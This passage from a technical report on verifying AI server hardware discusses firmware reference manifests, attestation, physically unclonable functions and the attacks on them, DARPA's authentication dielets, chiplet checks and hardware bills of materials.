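| Startup code from the network card | 2 | 41d2 | e09b | No match |

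The verifier first checks the Base RIM's signature, follows the certificate chain to the maker's root and confirms the hashes of the Support RIMs. It then requests the server's log and a fresh TPM-signed report of the register values.

Nobody has signed the server's log, so the verifier tests it against the TPM's report. It starts each register at zero and repeats the TPM's calculation. Leaving out the other entries that a real log would contain, the results are:

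Register 0 = H(0 || 7c1a)

Register 2 = H(0 || e09b)

If both match the signed values, the log is an accurate list of what the TPM received. An intruder could edit the log to show 41d2 for the network card, but H(0 || 41d2) would not match the TPM's value for register 2.

The verifier compares the log with the manifest only after that, and finds that the manifest has no match for e09b. The card may have received an update, a reseller may have replaced it, or somebody may have altered its code. A supplemental manifest from the reseller could account for the hash. Otherwise, the buyer can ask the card's maker whether it ever released code with that hash. If the manifest contained only register values, the verifier could tell that register 2 was wrong but not which of its entries caused the mismatch.

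This check covers the code that the card gives the server to run at startup. Checking the firmware that runs inside the card requires a separate signed report from the card and a manifest to compare the report with.

### How CoRIM differs from the Trusted Computing Group's formats

The Trusted Computing Group has a separate manifest for components such as graphics adapters and microprocessors (NSA, *TCG Component RIM*). It supports SPDM measurements. The IETF is developing a more general format called CoRIM (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026, *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest*).

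| | TCG manifest for whole machines | TCG manifest for components | CoRIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Startup measurements recorded in a TPM | Firmware of one model of part | Hardware and firmware of any device that can attest |
| File type | XML text | XML text or compact binary | Compact binary |
| Status | Version 1.1, April 2024 | Version 1, October 2025 | Draft 12, November 2026 |

In CoRIM, a manufacturer can specify a minimum security version number as well as exact hashes, so that a device still passes after an update raises the number. The minimum also helps against an intruder who reinstalls old, flawed firmware together with its genuine old manifest, because the version number would be too low even though the hashes would all match. A manifest can also describe undesired states, such as a version the manufacturer has withdrawn.

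Under CoRIM, the verifier should also record who made each claim. When a GPU reports a hash that appears in its maker's manifest, the verifier records that the maker agrees. If the hash does not appear there, the claim stays on record as made by the GPU alone. The buyer's policy must therefore require the maker's agreement, because a policy that only checked for a signed hash would accept the GPU without it.

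The two families are starting to merge. In August 2026 the Trusted Computing Group published rules for writing its component manifests as CoRIM files. *A CoRIM Profile for Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA) Endorsements* (Deshpande and Fossati, 2026) adapts CoRIM to Arm's system for protecting data in use. NVIDIA already publishes CoRIM files for some network equipment, but they follow draft 6 of the standard, according to NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. Until the IETF finishes the standard and manufacturers adopt the final version, a buyer's verifier may have to read several versions of CoRIM.

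### Linking the parts list to the firmware list

A reference integrity manifest (RIM) can expose altered firmware that a platform certificate misses, so a buyer needs both. In January 2026 the Trusted Computing Group published Platform Requirements for Certificates and RIMs, which defines how suppliers of business PCs and servers should provide the two together. It replaces a specification that covered only PCs, and it also covers components and changes made by resellers.

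A platform certificate can include a web address for the expected measurements, and the manifest has to include the same address. This is one link between the two records, and it lets a verifier that has checked the certificate find the right manifest without relying on files on the server's disk.

The requirements give buyers specific terms to put in a purchase contract. But they do not define the verification software, so the buyer still has to find or build a program that reads both records.

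### Why the manufacturer usually decides

The manufacturer compiled the firmware, so it knows the correct hash before anyone else. Birkholz and colleagues' CoRIM draft says that, ideally, only the company that knows most about a component should supply its values. For an AI server, this means several companies, because the GPU's maker knows the GPU's firmware and the server's maker knows the main board's firmware and settings. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, for confidential AI systems, reflects this division by combining NVIDIA's GPU manifests with CPU measurements preloaded into the verifier.

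NVIDIA distributes its reference values through an online Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service, the company generates the manifests while building each driver and each version of the GPU's startup firmware. They cover fixed hardware settings, firmware, the state of the hardware after startup, settings that change during operation, small programs that the driver loads into the GPU, and some proprietary data. The IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* shows how users can list the available manifests by version number, including those for network cards and switches.

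With a central service, buyers don't have to maintain a library of manifests, and an intruder in their network can't quietly replace the originals. But NVIDIA collects the IP address and unique identity of the GPUs that customers check, which some buyers may not want to disclose.

The larger concern, as with the H100, is that NVIDIA judges its own product. NVIDIA describes attestation as "independent confirmation" that systems are authentic and unmodified, but it also offers the service used to decide whether they are. Intel has combined these roles too. DCP's *Platform Security Services Overview* (2023), from an Intel subsidiary, lists certificates, signing, key generation, manifests and attestation as parts of a single service.

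Buyers can run the verifier themselves. NVIDIA supplies one for local use and, for its network products, also supports verifiers that customers write. This protects buyers against a false verdict from NVIDIA's verification service, but a local verifier still compares the GPU's measurements with hashes that NVIDIA chose. If an intruder altered the firmware inside NVIDIA's build system, the manifest would contain the altered firmware's hash, and every affected GPU would pass on any verifier. An outsider with a leaked signing key could produce an equally convincing manifest.

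### Missing manifests and false alarms

A more common problem will be a missing or outdated manifest. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* describes lookups that fail because the service has no manifest for a driver or firmware version. It tells users to check whether NVIDIA supports that version and, if the failure continues, to stop using it and report the problem.

That advice is sensible but can be hard to follow. If a manufacturer releases an urgent security update before its manifest, the buyer must either keep running the flawed firmware or run the update without a reference value. Buyers can require manufacturers to release both together. They should also configure their systems to distinguish a missing manifest from a wrong hash. NVIDIA's results make this possible because they show separately whether the verifier obtained each manifest and whether the measurements matched.

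A legitimate repair can also stop a device's measurements from matching the known good values. Some of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, had a faulty channel in their high-bandwidth memory. NVIDIA permanently switched off the channel by programming fuses in the chip, so customers could keep using the GPU. The repair changed the GPU's measurements, and NVIDIA lists five driver releases that did not recognize the change and could therefore cause a sound GPU to fail attestation. Driver version 550.127.05 fixed the problem.

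NVIDIA told customers that such failures were not a security vulnerability. A security team still can't assume that every failure on an old driver comes from a memory repair. It should install the newer driver, test the GPU again, and investigate if the mismatch remains.

### Using the owner's first reading

An owner can also measure a server on delivery and treat the results as the expected values. This works with equipment whose maker publishes no manifest. It also covers things the maker can't predict, such as the owner's choice of operating system and boot order.

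The Trusted Computing Group recommends that owners who reinstall a machine's software save the manifest that came with the machine, create a new one and sign it with a key that their organization has approved. It also recommends that they use a separate tool to confirm that the new manifest's measurements are correct before loading it into the verifier.

A baseline recorded on delivery treats any earlier tampering as normal, so removing the malicious code later would cause a mismatch. Comparing the first reading with the manufacturer's manifest is therefore important, because it would expose the tampering.

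Without a manifest, the owner can compare hashes from machines of the same model that arrived in different shipments. A server whose hash differs from the rest deserves an inspection. But this comparison would miss an alteration made to every server at the factory, because all the hashes would match.

### What does an outside firmware review add?

All these sources can confirm that firmware is unchanged, but none of them shows that it is free of serious flaws. The Open Compute Project's SAFE program uses outside reviewers to look for such flaws, and NCC Group examined Caliptra under it. According to the project, before SAFE customers often commissioned a review only once, at the time of purchase, so nobody caught problems that later updates introduced.

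Under the Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), a manufacturer hires an approved reviewer and gives it the source code. The reviews have three levels:

- *Scope 1* covers the code and design of one component.
- *Scope 2* adds the boundaries between parts of the system that trust each other to different degrees.
- *Scope 3* adds resistance to physical attacks.

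*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes tests in which NCC Group used fault injection to try to get past the firmware checks in a device's main chip. The team quickly showed that such attacks were plausible. A buyer worried about interdiction, the interception of goods in transit, should therefore look for a Scope 3 review of the root of trust.

After the review, the reviewer signs a short report that lists the vulnerabilities and identifies the firmware by its hash. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments* describes the report as a CoRIM object, so a verifier could look for a hash that both the manufacturer and an outside reviewer have signed. This is the closest thing to an independent reference value. It depends on the hash matching the code the reviewer read, so buyers should ask whether the reviewer compiled the firmware or accepted the manufacturer's hash.

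The program has some protection against friendly reviewers. A committee approves them, new ones serve a year on probation, and no reviewer may be controlled by a company it audits. But the manufacturer still chooses the reviewer and decides whether to publish the report. It can also leave out unfixed vulnerabilities, typically for up to 90 days, or delay the whole report. IOActive notes that manufacturers can share such findings with cloud customers under a confidentiality agreement. A small buyer may see only the public version, and can't tell whether a missing report means no review took place or the results were bad.

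Every production version of the firmware needs its own assessment, even if the reviewer only has to examine what changed since the previous version.

SAFE has no pass mark. In January 2026 the Open Compute Project added a list of requirements called S.O.L.I.D., which includes signed firmware, protection against reinstalling old versions, and measurements available through SPDM 1.5 or later. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article that promotes Keysight's review service, presents S.O.L.I.D. as the missing standard for reviewers to apply. A device can miss a requirement and still be judged secure if the reviewer explains why, so the buyer has to read that explanation.

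### Common verifiers and public logs

Each manufacturer uses its own format for evidence, so a verifier needs separate code for each. Shared verifiers such as Veraison and Trustee handle this with plug-ins. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) warns that a flaw in one plug-in can compromise the verifier's results for every other platform.

They propose that each device should supply, or point to, the program that checks its evidence. The verifier runs this program in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what the program can do. The verifier then adds the program's hash and, when available, its signer's key to the verdict, so the buyer can decide whether to trust the program. The researchers tested the idea with Intel and AMD processors but not GPUs. The sandboxed program was as fast as Trustee's own code for Intel, and for AMD it could add less than three milliseconds.

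This would make it easier for a buyer or a neutral company to run one verifier for a mixed rack. The verdict would still depend partly on the manufacturer, because the manufacturer would normally write the checking program, and Sadri Sinaki and colleagues assume that an approved program interprets its evidence correctly. Someone would also still have to supply the expected hashes.

A manufacturer, or someone who has stolen its key, could sign a special manifest for one customer's servers, and no other customer would see it. If manufacturers had to enter every manifest in a public log that nobody could secretly edit, everyone could see the special one. The IETF's SCITT project (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) has designed a general service of this kind, which records signed statements about products and returns a receipt for each. The public collection of SAFE reports is a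 more limited example that lets anyone look up which firmware hashes a reviewer has signed.

A log would protect a server buyer only if the buyer's verifier refused any manifest without a receipt. Someone would also have to watch the log for hashes that match no released version, and the manufacturer is best placed to recognize them. If the manufacturer were dishonest, outsiders would need the firmware file, and preferably its source code, to find out what an unfamiliar hash stood for.

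## Can a chip's physical variation, or an added security chiplet, prove its identity?

Every signed answer from a component depends on a secret inside its chip, and manufacturers often store that secret in fuses. A *physically unclonable function* (PUF) is a circuit whose output differs from chip to chip because of random manufacturing variation. A chip with a PUF can recreate its secret whenever it starts, so it doesn't have to store the secret while the power is off.

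### A fingerprint from ordinary memory

Most processors contain SRAM, a fast type of memory. Each SRAM cell has two small opposing circuits, and it holds a 0 or a 1 depending on which one overpowers the other. When the power comes on, before any software writes to the memory, tiny differences between the transistors determine each cell's value. Most cells start with the same value every time, so the startup pattern of a few thousand cells works as a fingerprint for the chip.

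The firmware has to read this pattern early in startup and then overwrite it, or later software could copy it. An ordinary restart may not be enough to produce a new reading. Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* that the memory keeps its old contents unless it loses power completely.

Engineers compare two readings by the share of bits that differ, called the *fractional Hamming distance*. The readings 10110100 and 10100100 differ in one bit out of eight, so their distance is 12.5%. Two distances matter for identification:

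- The *within-chip distance* compares two readings of the same chip. It should be close to zero.
- The *between-chip distance* compares readings of two different chips. It should be close to 50%, as it would be for random bits.

Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, measured within-chip and between-chip distances on 16 Arduino boards, which they switched on and off for two years at room temperature. The average within-chip distance rose from 2.49% to 2.97% because holding a cell's preferred value slowly weakens the transistor that gave the cell its preference. The between-chip distance stayed at about 46.8%. It was below 50% because 62.7% of the bits started as 1, so bits from two chips differed slightly less than half the time (2 × 0.627 × 0.373 = 0.468).

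Temperature had a larger effect in Zeinzinger and colleagues' experiment. They tested 14 boards of each of two closely related microcontrollers and compared every reading with a reference made at 25°C. At 50°C, the average distance from the reference was 5.35% for one model and 7.72% for the other. The highest value was 11.4%. A server chip could have the same problem if a factory records its reference at room temperature and a data center reads the chip while it is hot.

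### How many wrong bits should the verifier allow?

Suppose a verifier stores a 128-bit reading from each chip and accepts a new reading if no more than *t* bits differ. If each bit differs independently with probability *p*, the chance that exactly *k* bits differ is

P(k) = C(128, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(128 − k)

where C(128, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* bits out of 128. The chance of *false acceptance* is the sum of P(k) from 0 to *t*, using the between-chip distance for *p*. The chance of *false rejection* is the sum from *t* + 1 to 128, using the within-chip distance. The table uses 46.8% between chips, and either 3% or 7.72% within a chip.

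| Wrong bits allowed | Another chip passes | The right chip fails (3% noise) | The right chip fails (7.72% noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1.7 × 10^21 | 1 in 580 | 40% |
| 20 | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 3.4 billion | 1 in 1,200 |
| 30 | 1 in 24 million | Less than 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 110 million |

A limit of 20 works well at room temperature but would reject about one hot chip in 1,200. At 11.4% noise, the worst reading, it would reject about one chip in 18. A limit of 30 looks better for a server, because the risk of accepting the wrong chip is still small, at 1 in 24 million.

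These figures are only a guide because they assume that distances follow this binomial formula, whereas real errors come mostly from a minority of unstable cells. *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017) makes the same assumption.

Here too, a false acceptance means that another chip happens to have a similar fingerprint. But an intruder who has seen the 128 bits once can program a fake chip to send them. To prevent this, the chip can keep its fingerprint private and use it to make a key, or it can have so many possible challenges and responses that the verifier never needs to repeat one. Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues (2013), in *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*, call the first kind of PUF *weak* and the second *strong*. The names refer to the number of challenges, so a weak PUF can still be the safer choice.

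### Making a key from a noisy fingerprint

A single wrong bit makes a key useless, so chips use a *fuzzy extractor*, which corrects errors in the fingerprint with stored *helper data*.

Here is a simple version for one secret bit. At the factory, the chip generates the secret bit 1 and repeats it five times, giving 11111. Five of its memory cells read 01101. The chip combines the two by XOR, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ, and stores the result, 10010, as helper data. It then discards the secret and the reading. Later the cells read 01001, with one error. The chip combines this reading with the helper data in the same way and gets 11011. Most of these bits are 1, so the chip recovers the secret bit 1.

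The helper data doesn't have to be secret if the fingerprint is random enough. An intruder who reads the helper data 10010 knows only that either the cells held 01101 and the secret was 1, or the cells held 10010 and the secret was 0. With unbiased cells, these are equally likely. But if 62.7% of cells start as 1, as on Wang and colleagues' boards, the first is 63% likely. Real designs need an extra step to remove this bias.

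They also need better error correction. At 7.72% noise, the five-cell vote would get about 0.4% of key bits wrong, and a 128-bit key made this way would fail about 41% of the time. Wang and colleagues note that designers can build codes that handle error rates of up to 25%, though stronger codes take more memory cells and computation.

Small devices can reduce the work of error correction by choosing their most stable memory cells. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) combines this selection with a code that corrects only one error per block. After five hours of continuous operation, one of the tested selection thresholds could still leave two flipped bits, which is more than the code can correct. The designer therefore has to choose a stricter threshold, which uses more memory.

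Companies including NXP and Microsemi have sold products with SRAM PUFs. In a server component, the resulting key could serve as the device secret from which DICE derives its other keys. The verifier would see the same certificates and signatures as before, and the factory would still have to certify the public key. The benefit is that an intruder who opens a powered-off chip finds no stored secret to read. But the secret exists while the chip is running, and Rührmair and colleagues warn that an attacker could probe the memory's output as the chip reads it.

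### A race between two signals

In an *arbiter PUF*, two electrical signals start together and race through a series of stages. At each stage, one bit of the challenge determines whether the signals go straight ahead or swap paths. A circuit at the end, the arbiter, outputs one bit according to which signal arrives first, which depends on tiny differences in the wires and transistors. With 64 stages, there are 2^64 possible challenges.

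The verifier records some challenges and the chip's answers before the chip ships, then uses each pair only once. Recording old answers therefore doesn't help an intruder unless they can be used to predict new ones.

They usually do, because the delays simply add up. Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, give the standard model. Each challenge bit c is written as +1 for straight ahead or −1 for a swap, and the answer is

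r = sign(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wN·xN)

Each w is the delay difference that one stage adds and is fixed for the life of the chip. Each x is the product of the challenge bits from that stage to the end, because every later swap reverses the sign of that difference. An attacker who knows the challenge can calculate every x, so the only unknowns are the N values of w.

Each known answer narrows down those values. Suppose a three-stage PUF answers +1 when the x values are (+1, +1, +1), (+1, +1, −1) and (+1, −1, +1). w1 is added in all three cases, while w2 and w3 are each subtracted once, so w1 is probably large and positive. An attacker who therefore guesses +1 for (+1, −1, −1) will be right a little over 70% of the time. With 64 stages the attacker needs more answers, but the method is the same. Logistic regression, a standard learning algorithm, adjusts its estimates of w until they reproduce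 the known answers.

Rührmair and colleagues simulated a 64-stage arbiter PUF and found that 640 known answers were enough to predict new ones with 95% accuracy. With 18,050 answers, accuracy reached 99.9% after less than a second of training. The attacks worked almost as well on four million answers collected from real chips, half of them from custom 45-nanometer chips. Many such PUFs can answer millions of challenges per second, so an intruder who has the chip for a moment can collect all the data needed.

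### Hardened designs and the attacks on them

An *XOR arbiter PUF* gives the same challenge to several arbiter PUFs and combines their answers into one bit. The combined answer no longer follows a simple sum, so it is harder to learn. Combining the answers also makes the PUF less reliable, since an error in any component can change the result.

Rührmair and Sölter estimated in *PUF Modeling Attacks* (2014) that a design with eight components and 512-bit challenges was still practical to build but beyond the attacks of the time, though they acknowledged that this might prove too optimistic. Wisiol, Mursi and colleagues showed in *Neural-Network-Based Modeling Attacks on XOR Arbiter PUFs Revisited* (2021) that neural networks could attack larger designs with far fewer answers than before. *A New Security Boundary of Component Differentially Challenged XOR PUFs* (2022) reported that attacks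 could by then predict the answers of 64-bit designs with up to nine components with about 98% accuracy.

In one family of attacks, the attacker repeats the same challenge and looks for answers that change, because a changing answer means one of the races is close. Designers responded by making the PUFs more reliable or by blocking repeated challenges. *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (Sayadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023, revised April 2025) describes an attack that gets around both defenses by using slightly different challenges instead of repeating one. If a small change flips the answer, one of the races was probably close, and this lets the attacker learn the components one at a time.

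| Design with 64 stages | Answers collected | Prediction accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter PUF | 18,050 | 99.9% | Rührmair and colleagues |
| XOR PUF with 6 components | 200,000 | 99% | Rührmair and colleagues |
| Perfectly reliable XOR PUF with 10 components | 3.4 million | 93% | Sayadi and colleagues |

The last row combines the new technique with an earlier attack that did no better than guessing on its own. Each of its 200,000 training examples takes 17 challenges, which gives the total of 3.4 million. Sayadi and colleagues also modeled the components of a 16-component design with about 94% accuracy each. Errors add up when the components' answers are combined, so if the errors are independent, these models would predict the final answer only about 56% of the time. An attacker could still use them as a starting point for further training.

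Other designs have also been broken. Fei and colleagues list the Interpose PUF, proposed in 2018 and broken in 2020, and the Heterogeneous Feed-Forward PUF, proposed in 2020 and broken in 2024. Some broken designs had passed standard randomness tests. A new design can look secure only because nobody has yet adapted an attack to it.

Results like those in *Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF* (2026) therefore need some caution. Every learning model tested on the paper's design memorized its training data but did no better than guessing on new challenges. That is a good start, but it covers only the models tested. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) adds that an accuracy figure can mislead unless it is reported with the number of answers the attacker had, since one design may be broken after a thousand answers and another after a million.

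Fei and colleagues want to replace such tests with a calculation that doesn't depend on any particular learning algorithm. They simulate at least a million PUFs, group together those that give the same answers to the known challenges, and measure how often the members of a group also agree on new ones. Even one known answer gave an attacker a measurable advantage against both arbiter and feed-forward PUFs. The method is more useful for the first few answers than for the thousands that real attackers collect, because among a million simulated PUFs, hardly any two will give identical answers to a set of more than about 40 random challenges.

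The more dependable defense is to keep the raw answers inside the chip. If the chip hashes each answer before sending it, modeling attacks fail unless the attacker can probe the internal signals. But hashing requires error-free answers, so the chip also needs error correction. For a GPU or network card that already has cryptographic circuits, using an SRAM PUF to protect an ordinary signing key makes more sense.

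### DARPA's tiny authentication chips

PUFs have to be part of a chip's design. To identify chips that have no identity circuit of their own, the SHIELD program at DARPA, the US defense research agency, set out to develop a *dielet*, a chip 100 micrometers square that a manufacturer could insert into another chip's package. DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense* describes the aim as making counterfeiting too complex and slow to be worth the cost.

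An inspector holds a probe near the package. The probe powers the dielet by radio and relays messages between it and a remote server. The server sends a cryptographic challenge, and the dielet uses its secret key to answer. According to Route Fifty's *ISO* (2014), DARPA wanted each dielet to cost less than a penny and to be "fragile in the face of tampering", so that trying to remove it would destroy it.

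Two teams produced hardware. *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD) Using Small "Dielets"* describes a 20-micrometer-thick dielet that a team led by Northrop Grumman made with a 14-nanometer manufacturing process. SRI International embedded its dielet in the package of a Xilinx programmable chip and authenticated it with a reader connected to an Android device. In the program's final stages, a DARPA manager told AFCEA that the dielet cost less than one cent, while existing security devices started at 25 cents.

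SRI's demonstration shows that the dielet, reader and server can work together. The tag's value depends on a skilled counterfeiter being unable to move a dielet intact, which the demonstration doesn't show. The inspector also has to get the probe close to each package, which is easy with loose chips but much harder when a GPU is under a heat sink in a finished server.

### Checking the chiplets inside one package

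A *chiplet* is a small chip that a manufacturer combines with others in a single package. The chiplets may come from several companies, and someone at the packaging plant could substitute one without changing the outside of the package.

One solution is to add a security chiplet that checks its neighbors' signatures against the expected ones it stores. *SAFE-SiP* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) argues that this assumes an honest packaging company and can expose one supplier's signatures to another. It instead uses *multi-party computation*, a cryptographic method that lets several parties calculate a result together without revealing their inputs. The package can then confirm that a chiplet's signature is correct without revealing it to any other chiplet. *AuthenTree* (2025), by the same researchers, spreads the check over several chiplets arranged in a tree, so that no single chiplet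 has to be trusted with the decision.

*InterPUF* (2026) puts delay-based PUFs in the layer that connects the chiplets. This layer is also called an interposer, but it is a normal part of the package, unrelated to the interposers that attackers use. The design also uses multi-party computation, which matters because attackers can learn to predict many delay-based PUFs if they see enough answers. In simulations of the circuit, written in a hardware design language, the design scaled efficiently as chiplets were added. Simulation is weak evidence about noise, though. A real AI processor gets very hot, and only tests on finished packages can show how often heat would make a genuine chiplet fail the identity check.

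All these schemes also depend on *enrollment*, the step in which somebody records the correct signatures. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes the process for a single large chip. Its design scatters PUF cells, each made of six logic gates, among the chip's circuit blocks and combines the results into one chip identity, which is stored in a cloud database. A factory that secretly made extra chips would therefore also have to add their identities to the database.

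With chiplets, a signature recorded after assembly would not reveal any earlier swap. It is safer for each maker to record its chiplet's signature before shipping, and for the assembly plant to record which chiplets went into which package. The buyer could then compare the two records.

### When the right chip is in the wrong place

A genuine chip can sit on an altered board. If an intruder adds a device to the wires beside a GPU, the GPU's PUF will still produce the same key, because it depends only on variation inside the GPU. A dielet would not detect the added device either, because it identifies only itself and, as long as nobody has moved it, the package around it.

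A dealer can also remove a genuine chip from a scrapped server, clean it and sell it as new, and it will still pass every identity check. *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* proposes detecting such chips by the aging of their SRAM, which should move a used chip's fingerprint further from its original record. But on Wang and colleagues' boards, two years of use changed that distance by only about half a percentage point on average, while in Zeinzinger and colleagues' tests a change of 25°C could add more than three points. A buyer would therefore have to control the temperature carefully to identify a used chip this way.

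Someone could also unsolder a genuine GPU and install it in a different server, and the GPU's identity would move with it. Even with a PUF in every chip, the buyer would need a signed list of the keys that belong in each server.

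## What does a hardware bill of materials reveal, and what does it leave out?

A signed list of keys covers only the parts that can hold a key. A *hardware bill of materials* (HBOM) can list all the other parts and their makers, including every capacitor.

Factories have long needed a bill of materials to build anything complicated, but giving it to the buyer is a much newer idea. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) traces these lists back to itemized engineering drawings for weapons in the First World War.

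A platform certificate describes one machine, so it might list an EN-200 network card and its serial number. A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) for the EN-200 usually describes every card of that design, or every card in one production batch. It lists the chips on the card, the companies that made them and often the factories. A buyer can learn from it that all of these cards contain a chip from a company the buyer doesn't trust, but can't use it to tell one card from another.

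### CISA's framework

The main US guide is CISA's *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023). CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the working group that wrote the framework included Dell, HP, Microsoft and several government departments. Its use is voluntary. It groups buyers' reasons for wanting an HBOM under three headings:

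- *Compliance.* The buyer checks for parts that a law or contract forbids. For example, a US law presumes that goods made even partly in China's Xinjiang region may not enter the country, so an importer may have to trace parts through several levels of suppliers.
- *Security.* The buyer looks for counterfeit parts, parts with known vulnerabilities and companies it does not trust.
- *Availability.* The buyer looks for products that depend on one supplier or region. When a COVID lockdown closed businesses in Shenzhen, a buyer with HBOMs could have searched them for factories there.

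The framework then defines the data fields:

| Group of fields | What they record |
|---|---|
| Header | The list's author and dates, and the product it describes |
| Product details | The product's hardware or firmware version |
| Company names | The product's assembler, and each part's maker and supplier |
| Locations | Where companies make the parts, assemble the product, and package and test the chips |
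| Part information | Part numbers, type and description |
| Part details | The part's version and published specifications |
| Production details | Quantity, delivery time, share bought from each supplier, and lot or date code |

Field names that start with *fga* describe the finished product, and those that start with *comp* describe a component. Separate fields identify the company whose brand is on a product and the company that built it, which is useful for AI servers because the two are often different. The framework defines *comp_supplier* as the seller of a part that the manufacturer didn't buy directly from the part's maker, but its own chip example lists the brand owner in that field, so two manufacturers could easily fill it in differently.

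A buyer who asks only for the "security" fields will not get the lot or date code, which CISA assigns to availability alone but which the buyer needs to trace a bad batch of parts. The framework also covers which company provides a part's firmware but not where the firmware originated, so an HBOM cannot replace a reference integrity manifest.

Inconsistent names cause more trouble than missing fields. The framework reports 21 part numbers for what a buyer might call a 64-gigabyte Samsung DDR4 memory module. A single part can also have more than one name, as with Qualcomm's Snapdragon 888, which is also called the SM8350. Companies also rename parts after mergers, and a banned company may sell through a subsidiary with another name. A simple text search of a bill of materials can therefore miss a banned part that is listed there.

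### Formats that software can read

An HBOM can be a spreadsheet, but a buyer with thousands of servers needs a format that software can search. One such format is CycloneDX, which began as a format for listing software components. Ecma International, which standardizes it, includes HBOMs among the format's uses.

CycloneDX publishes a sample entry for an industrial sensor that gives the sensor's serial number, lot number, production time and position on the circuit board ("PCB1, slot 5"). It also links to separate lists for the product's design and manufacture. An HBOM in this form can describe an individual part in almost as much detail as a platform certificate does, but it contains no proof that the part is in a particular machine.

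Converting between formats can lose information. In its 2023 guide, CISA found no direct CycloneDX equivalent for many of the guide's fields, including factory locations and lot codes, and told developers to create their own fields where necessary. Buyer and supplier then have to agree on what those fields mean. CISA said HBOMs would need further industry discussion and trials before companies could exchange them reliably.

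### One server board at three depths

How much a buyer can do with an HBOM depends on how far down the list goes. Here are three entries that might describe the same server board, with invented companies and parts:

| Depth | Sample entry | What the buyer can find |
|---|---|---|
| Subassemblies | Management module MM-4, assembled by Alder in Malaysia | Boards that contain the module or depend on that factory |
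| Chips | Flash chip FL-256, sold by Birch, made in Taiwan and packaged in Malaysia | Boards with a flawed chip or a chip from a banned company |
| Passive parts | 10-microfarad capacitor, 212 per board, from Cedar or Dogwood | Boards that may contain a recalled capacitor |

The subassembly list is short and easy to maintain, but it omits the chips on the management module. If researchers find a flaw in the FL-256 flash chip, the buyer has to ask Alder whether the module contains one. With a chip-level list, the buyer can check immediately and may find the same chip on the network card too.

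To get this level of detail, the board's maker needs lists from its own suppliers. CISA recommends a separate HBOM for each assembly, linked to the others by part number. If Alder refuses to provide one, the board's list has a gap where the management controller is.

*Passive parts* are simple components such as capacitors and resistors. A board's designers often approve several makers for each one, so that production can continue when one maker runs out. Suppose the buyer owns 4,000 servers, whose boards came from four production batches:

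| Batch | Servers | Capacitor fitted | Date code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | Cedar | Week 11 |
| B | 900 | Dogwood | Week 14 |
| C | 700 | Dogwood | Week 19 |
| D | 1,200 | Cedar | Week 22 |

Dogwood then recalls the capacitors it made in weeks 18 to 20. An HBOM for the design shows only that either maker's part is acceptable, so all 4,000 servers are suspect. CISA's framework has a field for each supplier's share. With an entry of 40% for Dogwood, the buyer could estimate that about 1,600 servers contain its capacitors, but couldn't identify them. A list for each batch narrows the search to the 1,600 servers in batches B and C. With date codes as well, the buyer needs to inspect only the 700 in batch C.

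To find those 700 machines, the buyer still needs the supplier's record of which board serial numbers belong to batch C, and an inventory of where each board is now. Without both, the buyer can learn from even a perfect HBOM only that the bad capacitors are somewhere in the data center.

### Suppliers' objections

A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) can expose trade secrets, such as a company's design choices and its best suppliers. CERT-In's *Technical Guidelines* (2025), from India's national computer emergency team, acknowledge that HBOMs contain highly sensitive design information and recommend encryption and access controls. CISA left open whether HBOMs should be public and what right a customer has to see one.

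The objection to disclosure is weaker for chips than for commercial details. A competitor can buy the server, open it and read the markings on most of the chips, but it can't learn each component supplier's share or delivery time that way. A server supplier could therefore disclose parts and factories under a confidentiality agreement and withhold the purchasing data. A supplier that won't release the list at all could still agree to search it when a customer asks about a particular part.

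An HBOM can be expensive to compile. A manufacturer already has a parts list for its own factory, but may have to collect much of the rest from hundreds of suppliers and reconcile their part numbers. CISA responds that a supplier's written statement of compliance is valid only for the day it is made. The buyer can check an HBOM again whenever the government bans another company, so the supplier doesn't have to answer a new questionnaire each time. This is a good argument for large customers with many legal restrictions, but it is less persuasive for a small manufacturer whose customers have never asked for an HBOM.

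In *Your CBOM Is a Target List With a Long Half-Life*, Ivezic (2026) argues that an inventory of a company's cryptography shows attackers its weakest points and stays useful to them for years. The same reasoning applies to a hardware bill of materials, because owners replace chips much less often than they update software. An attacker who plans to alter servers in transit could use it to learn which flash chip to prepare for and which substitutes would not arouse suspicion.

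An attacker could learn much of what is in a manufacturer's hardware bill of materials for a product line by buying a server from that line. The buyer's own version needs stronger protection, because it may show which machines contain a flawed chip and where they are.

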